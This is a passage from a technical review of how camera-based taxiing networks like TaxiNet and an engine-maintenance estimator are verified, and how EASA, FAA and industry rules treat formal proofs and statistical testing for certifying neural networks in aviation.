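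Robustness on single images also does not show where the aircraft will be after many steps. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) therefore searched for the most likely sequence of image disturbances that leads to a failure. This method can find failures but cannot rule them out. *SAVER* (2024) instead used 381 random samples to assess an aircraft that starts 5 metres off the centreline, with noise added to every pixel. The test could not establish a 90% chance that the aircraft was within 1 metre of the centreline after 100 metres of taxiing. Random noise is also a poor model of changes in the weather.

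### Contracts between components

In their 2018 work on compositional verification, Păsăreanu and colleagues proposed checking the parts of such a system separately, using assume-guarantee contracts. A contract states what a component guarantees as long as its surroundings meet a stated assumption. For a taxiing aircraft, the simplest form of the argument is:

1. The controller and the aircraft's motion keep the aircraft on the taxiway if the estimates meet assumption A.
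2. The camera and the network produce estimates that meet A.
3. Therefore, the whole system keeps the aircraft on the taxiway.

Neither of the first two steps involves the whole system, so engineers can use a different tool for each. They can also test a step instead of proving it, but then the conclusion is only as strong as the tests. If two components each rely on the other's guarantee, the argument also needs an induction, for example over time, to avoid being circular.

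The second step is the obstacle for TaxiNet because nobody has a formula for the images. Researchers have responded by measuring how often the estimates are wrong, working out which errors matter, and replacing the camera with a network that generates images.

### A table of error probabilities

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, removed the camera and the network from their model and put a table of error probabilities in their place. They ran Boeing's network on 11,108 labelled images, grouping the aircraft's position into five bands across a 16-metre strip and its heading into three ranges. The results for heading were:

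| Actual heading | Images | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

In the first row, the network's estimate was "straight" for 4,748 images, "left" for 2,139 and "right" for 148. Dividing each count by the row total of 7,035 gives the percentages. Whenever the aircraft in the model points straight ahead, the model samples the estimated heading with these probabilities. The table's size depends on the number of bands and ranges, not on the size of the network.

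The network placed the aircraft on the wrong side of the centreline for only eight images, but it classified 211 right-pointing images as left-pointing. Păsăreanu and colleagues write that it does not make "blatant" errors, such as placing an aircraft on the wrong side of the centreline, which is nearly true of position but not of heading.

Adding simple rules for the controller and the aircraft's movement turns the table into a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, then adds up the probabilities of all paths that lead to an error, defined as the aircraft being more than 8 metres from the centreline or having turned more than 35 degrees.

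For an aircraft that starts centred and straight, the likeliest way off the taxiway takes three steps:

1. The controller turns right, with a probability of 26.6%. This happens mainly when the position estimate is "centred" (84.2%) and the heading estimate is "left" (30.4%), a combination with a probability of 25.6%.
2. The aircraft is now right of centre and pointing right. It should turn left, but with a probability of 19.9% the controller keeps it going straight.
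3. The aircraft is now far to the right and still pointing right. With a probability of 17.2%, the controller again keeps it going straight, and it leaves the taxiway.

Multiplying the three gives a probability of 0.91%. The matching route on the left has a probability below 0.01%, so the network's errors on right-pointing images account for nearly all the risk.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time guard based on neuron activation rules. They used Prophecy on a separate set of 5,554 images to find rules that indicate an error of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. When an image matches one of these rules, the system discards it and takes another, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. The guard rejected 18% of the 11,108 images. Accuracy on the remaining images was 76% for heading and 66% for position, compared with 70% and 62% without the guard.

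The study shows its results as graphs, but its appendix prints the full model, which gives these values for three steps:

| Error within three steps | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the taxiway | 0.91% | 0.40% |
| Turning more than 35 degrees | 1.7% | 0.76% |

The guard more than halves both risks, but even the lower figures are very high for three steering decisions.

These values were calculated as if the percentages in the table were exact, although some are based on few images. Only 629 images show the aircraft far to the right, and the network placed 24% of them in the centre band. The 95% confidence interval for that figure extends about 3 percentage points either way. The tool FACT combines such uncertainties into an interval for the final probability. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed these intervals at confidence levels from 95% to 99% and found that they were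 narrower with the guard than without it.

PRISM analysed 29 steps in under a tenth of a second, whereas FACT could not go beyond three steps within two hours. To reach even three steps, the researchers left out any error that never occurred in their data, which treats such errors as impossible.

The model also draws each estimate independently of the previous one, so ten rejections in a row have a probability of about 3 in 100 million. But pictures taken moments apart show the same light and shadows, so one rejected image makes the next rejection more likely. Errors can persist too, because a shadow that makes the network report "left" at one step may well do so again at the next. The true risk could then be much higher than the figure in the table.

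### Deriving what perception must get right

The same group derives the assumption A in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023). They leave out the camera and the network and allow the estimates to take any value. Their algorithm works backwards from the error states to find the estimates that could lead to an error, and forbids only those. This makes A the weakest possible assumption, so a perception system keeps the modelled aircraft safe if and only if it meets A.

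Suppose the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 metres right of centre and pointing between 11.7 and 35 degrees to the right. It must turn left immediately. With three position bands, the controller does so for three of the nine possible estimates:

- centred and pointing right
- right of centre and pointing straight
- right of centre and pointing right

The first two are wrong but harmless, so A permits them. A developer can test the network against this rule one image at a time. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industry partner uses such rules to help define requirements for the network.

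TaxiNet does not meet requirements of this kind. In the five-band model, an aircraft that is far to the right and pointing right must also turn left, but the error table implies a different command about 20% of the time. So the second step of the contract argument fails, and the assumption can be used only as a monitor while the aircraft is moving.

Such a monitor can use only the estimates, because the system does not know the aircraft's true position. It therefore accepts only sequences of estimates that are safe whatever the true positions are. It accepts an endless series of "centred and straight" estimates, because an aircraft that starts out centred and straight will then never turn. This is safe in the model, which has no crosswind or uneven ground to push the aircraft sideways, but on a real taxiway these estimates could hide a slow drift.

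The monitors are much smaller than the model of the controller and aircraft. With three position bands, the monitor has 7 states and the model has 99. With 101 bands, the monitor has 301 states and the model has 92,709. But a monitor this strict may interrupt the aircraft often. For both versions of TaxiNet that Păsăreanu and colleagues examined, the probability of violating the assumption approached 1 as the run grew longer.

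### Replacing the camera with an image generator

A third approach gives the verifier a mathematical model of the camera. For a simple scene, the model can be a geometric formula. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) uses the perspective of an ideal camera to relate an aircraft's position during landing to the image of the runway. Such formulas are harder to write for shadows, worn paint and other irregular features.

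Katz and colleagues instead trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on 10,000 simulated images from a 200-metre stretch of one runway. In a GAN, one network, the generator, produces images and another learns to distinguish them from the training images. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that vary other details, such as which part of a painted dash is visible. They then simplified the generator to a ReLU network with four hidden layers.

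Connecting the generator's output to the input of the small TaxiNet makes a single network with four inputs instead of 128. The rest of the method resembles the cell-by-cell analysis of the collision-avoidance networks. It divides the range of positions and headings into 16,384 cells, and for each cell a verifier finds the lowest and highest steering angles that any generated image could cause.

The aircraft provably stays within 10 metres of the centreline if it starts anywhere on the runway with a fairly small heading error. If it starts within 10 degrees of straight, it reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive for aircraft that start near the edge and point outwards, which may not have enough room to turn back.

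This proof allows any image the generator can produce at every step, including a long run of misleading ones, whereas the Markov chain analysis assumes that errors are independent. But the proof covers only images the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the closest such image. The distances were mostly small, but an exact match is unlikely, so strictly speaking the proof may not cover even the training images. An alternative generator produced images that lacked large parts of the centreline dashes, so a proof based on it would have had little bearing on the real runway.

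*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) makes the analysis more precise by combining the generator, the controller and the aircraft's motion over several steps into one large network, so that the bounds account for how position and steering depend on each other. In the taxiing example, the older method's final set of reachable states was 175% larger than the new method's. The added precision helps to prove more about the generated images, but does not make them more realistic.

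### When the light or the runway changes

The 2023 probability study assumes that the images in operation follow the same distribution as the 11,108 in the dataset. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters by dividing Boeing's images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet estimated the heading range correctly for 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. In dark images where the aircraft was centred and straight, the network estimated 621 times that it was pointing left and gave the right answer only 499 times.

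They built an error table for each lighting condition and computed the worst-case probability of an error over two stretches of 20 steps. The aircraft starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%.

| Light in the first and second stretch | Worst-case probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
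| One table from all images | 30.7% |

The pooled table overstates the risk of error tenfold for a bright day and greatly understates it for a dark one. Watson and colleagues also give a rule for light that changes in an unknown order. Suppose that the probability of an error on any stretch is at most ε if the aircraft's starting position meets a certain condition, and that its position still meets this condition after each stretch without an error. Then the probability of an error over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 1% and ten stretches, that is 9.6%. The rule still needs an error table for every environmental condition, so it gives no guarantee for snow if the dataset contains no snow.

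Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, propose a way to check whether an old safety result still applies in a new environment:

1. Replace each error probability with a confidence interval, and have the model checker find the worst case within all the intervals.
2. Collect labelled data in the new environment and compute which error probabilities are plausible there.
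3. For each state, compute the chance that the new probabilities lie inside the old intervals.

The result combines a confidence level with a lower bound on the probability of safety, such as "with 70% confidence, the system is safe in the new environment with a probability of at least 90%". For TaxiNet, intervals computed from bright images would almost certainly exclude the error rates in the dark, so the check should reject the old result.

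Peper and colleagues tested it on a simple navigation task, not on TaxiNet. The confidence was 65–78% when the environment had not changed and 0% in ten environments with a large shift, where the success rate fell from 100% to about 50% or less. They left out smaller shifts because they could not clearly label them as inside or outside the model. They also summarised each environment by the median confidence over all states, so the new error rates could fall outside the intervals in almost half the states without lowering the median. On a taxiway, those could be the states near the edge.

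Image generators can also represent a range of conditions if their extra inputs have a physical meaning. In a GAN, these inputs are arbitrary numbers, so a proof over all their values does not correspond to any stated range of weather. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) train generators whose extra inputs are physical quantities, such as lighting. Their smallest generator for taxiing images had 50,000 parameters and matched unseen simulator images better than the earlier GAN, which had 232,000.

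Akinwande and colleagues did not verify the taxiing system with the new generator. Their closed-loop proofs are about a car's emergency braking. Verification with colour images took 550 GPU-hours and proved 4,677 of 10,000 groups of starting states safe, found failures in 3,498 and left 1,825 undecided. They trained and tested the generators only on simulated images, and they state that no formal guarantee connects a generator to the camera it replaces.

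## An engine-maintenance estimator and the certification rules

A proof about a neural network helps an aircraft maker only if an aviation authority accepts it as evidence. In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the avionics company Collins Aerospace published a joint study of this question, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA). Its test case was a network that estimates how long mechanical bearings in airborne equipment will last before they need replacing (their remaining useful life).

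Maintenance crews use the estimate on the ground, so an error in it has less immediate consequences than a wrong turn advisory. According to Ladner and colleagues, pilots could also use such estimates to monitor the health of components during a flight.

### What the estimator has to satisfy

The network's input is a window of sensor readings, with several measurements taken at several successive moments. Its output is a single number instead of a choice between classes, so the properties limit how that number can change. Collins contributed three such networks to the verification competition, with three kinds of property:

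| Property | What varies | What the estimate must do |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 2 to 16 readings in a known window, by 5–40% | Stay close to its original value |
| Monotonicity | Readings in a known window, shifted by 5–20% | Move only in the expected direction |
| If-then | Readings within stated ranges | Stay within an expected range |

Under monotonicity, for example, signs of greater wear should never lengthen the estimated life. Of the 62 competition queries about these networks, 17 had counterexamples.

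The names of the properties differ between documents. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a talk about Collins's work, Cofer (2023) uses "stability" for the effect of small disturbances around known data, which is called "robustness" in the competition. Cofer reserves "robustness" for inputs near the edge of the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work.

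In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) checked stability and monotonicity around each point in a representative set of test data, although ideally both properties would hold for every possible window. Checking locally makes monotonicity easier to express because one of the two inputs being compared is a test point whose output is already known, whereas in a global query both inputs are unknown.

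The verification then had two steps. The first, abstract interpretation, is similar to bound propagation and computes limits that contain every output the network could produce in the region. If these limits are too loose to prove the property, the second step runs the network on simulated inputs to look for a counterexample. A query can remain undecided if neither step succeeds.

Local checks can miss violations of a global property. In the small example network, the claim that y1 never falls when x1 rises is false, as the counterexample starting at (0, 2) showed. But raising x1 by up to 0.2 from (1, −1) raises y1 from 1 to 1.06, so a local check there succeeds. If all the test points resembled (1, −1), every local check would succeed. Kirov and colleagues left it to later work to determine how well their local properties approximate the global ones.

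EASA concluded that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for some key certification objectives. It also wrote that the tools need to scale better, and the study recommends no particular tool. When EASA announced the results, it went slightly further, describing some formal methods as "efficient means of compliance" with its objectives.

Collins had an interest in this conclusion. The project goals Cofer lists include proposing formal methods as an anticipated means of compliance and "positioning Collins as a tech leader in the area". The study is good evidence that the regulator takes proofs seriously, but it covered only one maintenance network, so it does not show that proofs would be enough for a flight control system.

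### Why learned weights do not fit the software rules

Developers of conventional airborne software follow a standard called DO-178C. They write requirements, refine them into more detailed ones, and write code to meet them. They also record which requirement each part of the code serves. This practice, called traceability, lets a reviewer find the code that implements any requirement and the reason for any piece of code.

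The developers derive tests from the requirements and measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests run. If no test reaches some part of the code, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may do something the requirements don't call for. The amount of evidence required depends on the design assurance level (DAL), which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it has no effect on safety. At level A, the tests must also satisfy MC/DC, the measure that DeepConcolic adapted for neurons.

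Neither check works for a trained network. In the small example network, the weight from N12 to N21 is −0.2, but no requirement specifies that value. Structural coverage is too easy to achieve. A program for this network needs only a loop that multiplies and adds, plus one if-statement for the ReLU. The input (1, −1) turns N11 on and N12 off, so this one test gives full statement and branch coverage, but it reveals nothing about the tie at (1, 0.5).

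Cofer makes both objections and concludes that the main difficulty is showing that training has introduced no unintended behaviour. A verifier can sometimes check for such behaviour, as coverage was meant to do. Cofer describes how Liu, Cofer and Osipychev used Marabou to analyse a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. Marabou showed that the network always turned the ownship away when two aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart. But it also found unintended behaviour, in which the ownship failed to turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

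DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, already covers the use of formal methods on conventional aviation software. For a neural network, the harder problem is often deciding what to prove. EASA (2026) explains in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific that requirements passed down from the system level may not fully describe the behaviour of software that learns from data.

Some networks can still fit the existing process. Christensen and colleagues cite work showing that selected applications, including a runway-sign classifier, are compatible with it up to level C. They write that higher levels need assurance methods designed for AI.

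### Where the rules stand in late 2026

EASA's approach is "learning assurance", which adds checks on the data, the training and the trained model to the usual development process. According to Christensen and colleagues, it requires a measurable limit on how much worse the network performs on new data, verification against requirements, and evidence of stable and robust behaviour across the whole operational design domain.

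These objectives appear in EASA's Concept Paper on AI, which is guidance, not law. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that cooperate with them and act under their oversight (Level 2). The maintenance estimator fits Level 1. In June 2026, EASA released a draft of Issue 3, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations where a person may not be present (Level 3). Comments were due by 12 August (EASA, 2026).

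Binding rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. EASA presents them as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reports that the notice is the first part of a two-stage proposal. In September 2026, EASA still described it as a proposal.

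Under the EASA guidance, applicants can meet some objectives with formal proof, but they can also use other evidence. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) read the guidelines as advocating formal methods, both during training and when checking the finished model, and cite ForMuLA as the concrete example. In its September 2026 paper, however, EASA lists robustness testing among the expected evidence and does not mention formal methods. EASA has also funded MLEAP, a research project that builds on ForMuLA. EASA lists the project's three test cases as ACAS Xu, speech recognition for air traffic control, and visual inspection for maintenance.

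The American body SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE are also jointly writing an industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which would give manufacturers an agreed process for machine learning on aircraft. In the conference keynote *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, Kirov (2026) described it as still in development, and Christensen and colleagues call it forthcoming.

Cofer outlined an earlier draft with four stages:

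1. Define the operational design domain, collect data that represent it, and train the model.
2. Verify the trained model's generalization (its behaviour on new inputs), stability and robustness.
3. Write software that runs the model, using conventional methods.
4. Check that the software on the aircraft's own hardware keeps the properties of the trained model.

The fourth stage matters for proofs, since most verifiers assume exact arithmetic. The outline sets goals for the second stage without prescribing a technique.

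Cofer proposes beginning with two easier groups of applications. For functions whose failure would have only minor effects (level D), developers could treat the network as a black box and test it against its requirements. Networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs could be used at levels up to A, if developers justify the absence of unintended behaviour. They could do so with formal methods, conventional mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data. Networks that take images would not yet qualify.

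In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 roadmap distinguishes networks whose weights stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service, and it favours starting with low-risk uses. The roadmap sets direction but does not require proof.

The FAA also sponsors research on more critical uses. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies the Overarching Properties approach, in which the developer argues for three claims instead of completing a fixed list of activities. The claims are that the specified behaviour is the right one, that the system behaves as specified, and that anything in it beyond the specification does no unacceptable harm. A formal proof could support the second claim, but the developer chooses what evidence to use.

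Whichever rules apply, the authority also has to trust the verifier. EASA suggests that an AI-based tool may not need its own approval if someone checks its output fully and independently. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool should go through an approval process that matches the risk. The same reasoning favours verifiers that produce proof certificates, because a small proof checker would be much easier to approve than Marabou or α,β-CROWN.

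### The case for statistical certification

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (April 2026) argued that regulators should certify AI systems with statistics instead of exact verification. They say exact verification is impractical beyond a few thousand neurons because the problem is NP-complete. They also object that solvers need a network's weights, which companies that sell AI systems rarely disclose.

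They propose that an authority first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it covers. A statistical tool would then estimate the system's failure rate by running it, without access to the weights. Their tool for a single input, RoMA, works as follows:

1. Change the input at random many times, within a set limit.
2. Run the network on each version and record the highest score it gives to any wrong label.
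3. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). If they do not, apply a mathematical transformation intended to make them fit.
4. Use the curve to calculate how often a wrong label's score would exceed a chosen threshold.

A second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for a random set of correctly classified inputs from one category and averages the results.

Levy and Perl cite a comparison on the ACAS Xu networks, where RoMA's estimates differed from exactly computed probabilities by less than 1%. RoMA took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours and timed out after 24 hours on slightly larger networks. However, the exact method computes what share of a region violates a property, which is harder than deciding whether any violation exists. The best verifiers can now do the latter for ACAS Xu in seconds.

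Their objection about size is also too broad. The best verifiers can handle far larger networks when the query covers only small changes to one image, though the objection still holds for wide input regions of large networks. Not having the weights is a serious obstacle for an outside auditor of a commercial product, but much less so in aviation, where the company applying for approval usually has the network and the authority can ask to see it.

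### What a billion hours would take

The simplest statistical guarantee does not assume a normal distribution. If a network fails in a fraction p of situations, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So if n trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. For example, a thousand trials without a failure give an upper limit of 0.3%.

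This works for a network of any size, but it can miss rare errors. If 100 random points all miss the small triangle of counterexamples in the first section's enlarged rectangle, the limit is 3%, which is correct but does not show that violations exist. It takes about 750 points to have a 95% chance of hitting the triangle.

For critical functions such as flight control, Levy and Perl use aviation's target of at most one failure in a billion hours. Showing this by testing requires 3/n to be no more than one in a billion, so n must be at least 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take one aircraft about 340,000 years of continuous flight, or 10,000 aircraft about 34 years. One failure along the way would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and retraining the network would restart the count.

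Simulation is faster, but its results depend on how well the simulator matches real traffic. Julian and colleagues simulated 10 million encounters for their collision-avoidance networks. Even if none had ended in a near collision, the upper limit on the near-collision rate would have been 3 per 10 million encounters. That meets the target only if such encounters occur no more than once every 300 flight hours.

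RoMA can report much smaller probabilities because it extrapolates. Suppose the highest score for an incorrect label averages 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and an error requires a score above 0.5. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, and about one value in a billion from a normal distribution falls beyond it. RoMA could therefore estimate an error probability of one in a billion from a thousand samples.

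But a thousand samples show only the middle of the distribution. If one change in 10,000 switches the network to a different activation pattern with a wrong answer, nine times in ten the samples will include no such change, and the true failure rate will be 100,000 times the estimate. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores do not always follow a normal distribution, and give the example of language models reading text with typing errors.

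gRoMA adds an error margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of random samples is likely to stray from the true average. With 1,000 inputs, the margin at 95% confidence is about 4.3 percentage points. That could be useful for comparing two image classifiers, but it is tens of millions of times larger than a target of one in a billion. The margin also covers only the error from sampling inputs, not errors in the individual RoMA estimates.

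Aviation does not use testing to show that conventional software meets this target either. The number applies to a function of the whole aircraft, such as flight control, and DO-178C assigns no failure rate to the software inside it. Authorities rely on requirements, reviews, tests and coverage, and they require more evidence at higher software levels. Aviation practice therefore supports a purely statistical certificate less than Levy and Perl suggest.

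### The reply from formal methods

Developers usually estimate a network's error on new data statistically. In *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, Clavière, also at Collins, presents a method for bounding that error mathematically. Unlike a statistical bound, a proven bound has no confidence level attached.

The small network shows how such a bound can work in principle. At (1, −1), y1 is 1, and it provably stays between 0.9 and 1.1 in the box where each input changes by up to 0.1. Suppose y1 estimates a physical quantity, the estimate was off by 0.05 when tested at (1, −1), and the quantity can change by at most 0.1 within the box. The error anywhere in the box is then at most 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.25. The bound on the change in y1 comes from a proof, but the bound on the change in the quantity has to come from knowledge of the physical system.

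To cover the whole operational design domain, developers would need to test at least one point in every box. This is feasible for five inputs with 20 intervals each, which give 3.2 million boxes, but 100 inputs would give 20¹⁰⁰, far too many to test. Cofer therefore expects progress on simple networks first and considers vision systems a continuing problem at the highest levels of assurance.

A proof does not provide a failure rate per flight hour. If a network is provably correct in 99.9% of the situations an aircraft meets, it could still fail in the other 0.1%. Calculating a failure rate therefore requires a statistical estimate of how often those situations occur.

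The aircraft's design can reduce the required numbers. Cofer describes a collision-avoidance demonstration that paired a neural-network planner with a conventional backup planner. A separate program predicted where each plan would take the aircraft and chose between them. One scenario used a deliberately defective network.

Suppose the network in such a system gives a dangerous plan once in 10,000 hours, and the selector and backup fail to correct one dangerous plan in 100,000. The system would then have one uncorrected failure in a billion hours. Showing each rate with 95% confidence takes 30,000 hours without a dangerous plan from the network and 300,000 successful corrections by the selector and backup, both realistic in simulation. The selector and backup are also conventional programs, so developers can verify them with existing methods. But multiplying the two rates assumes that the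 failures are independent. If both planners use the same faulty position sensor, they can fail together, and the real risk could be far higher.
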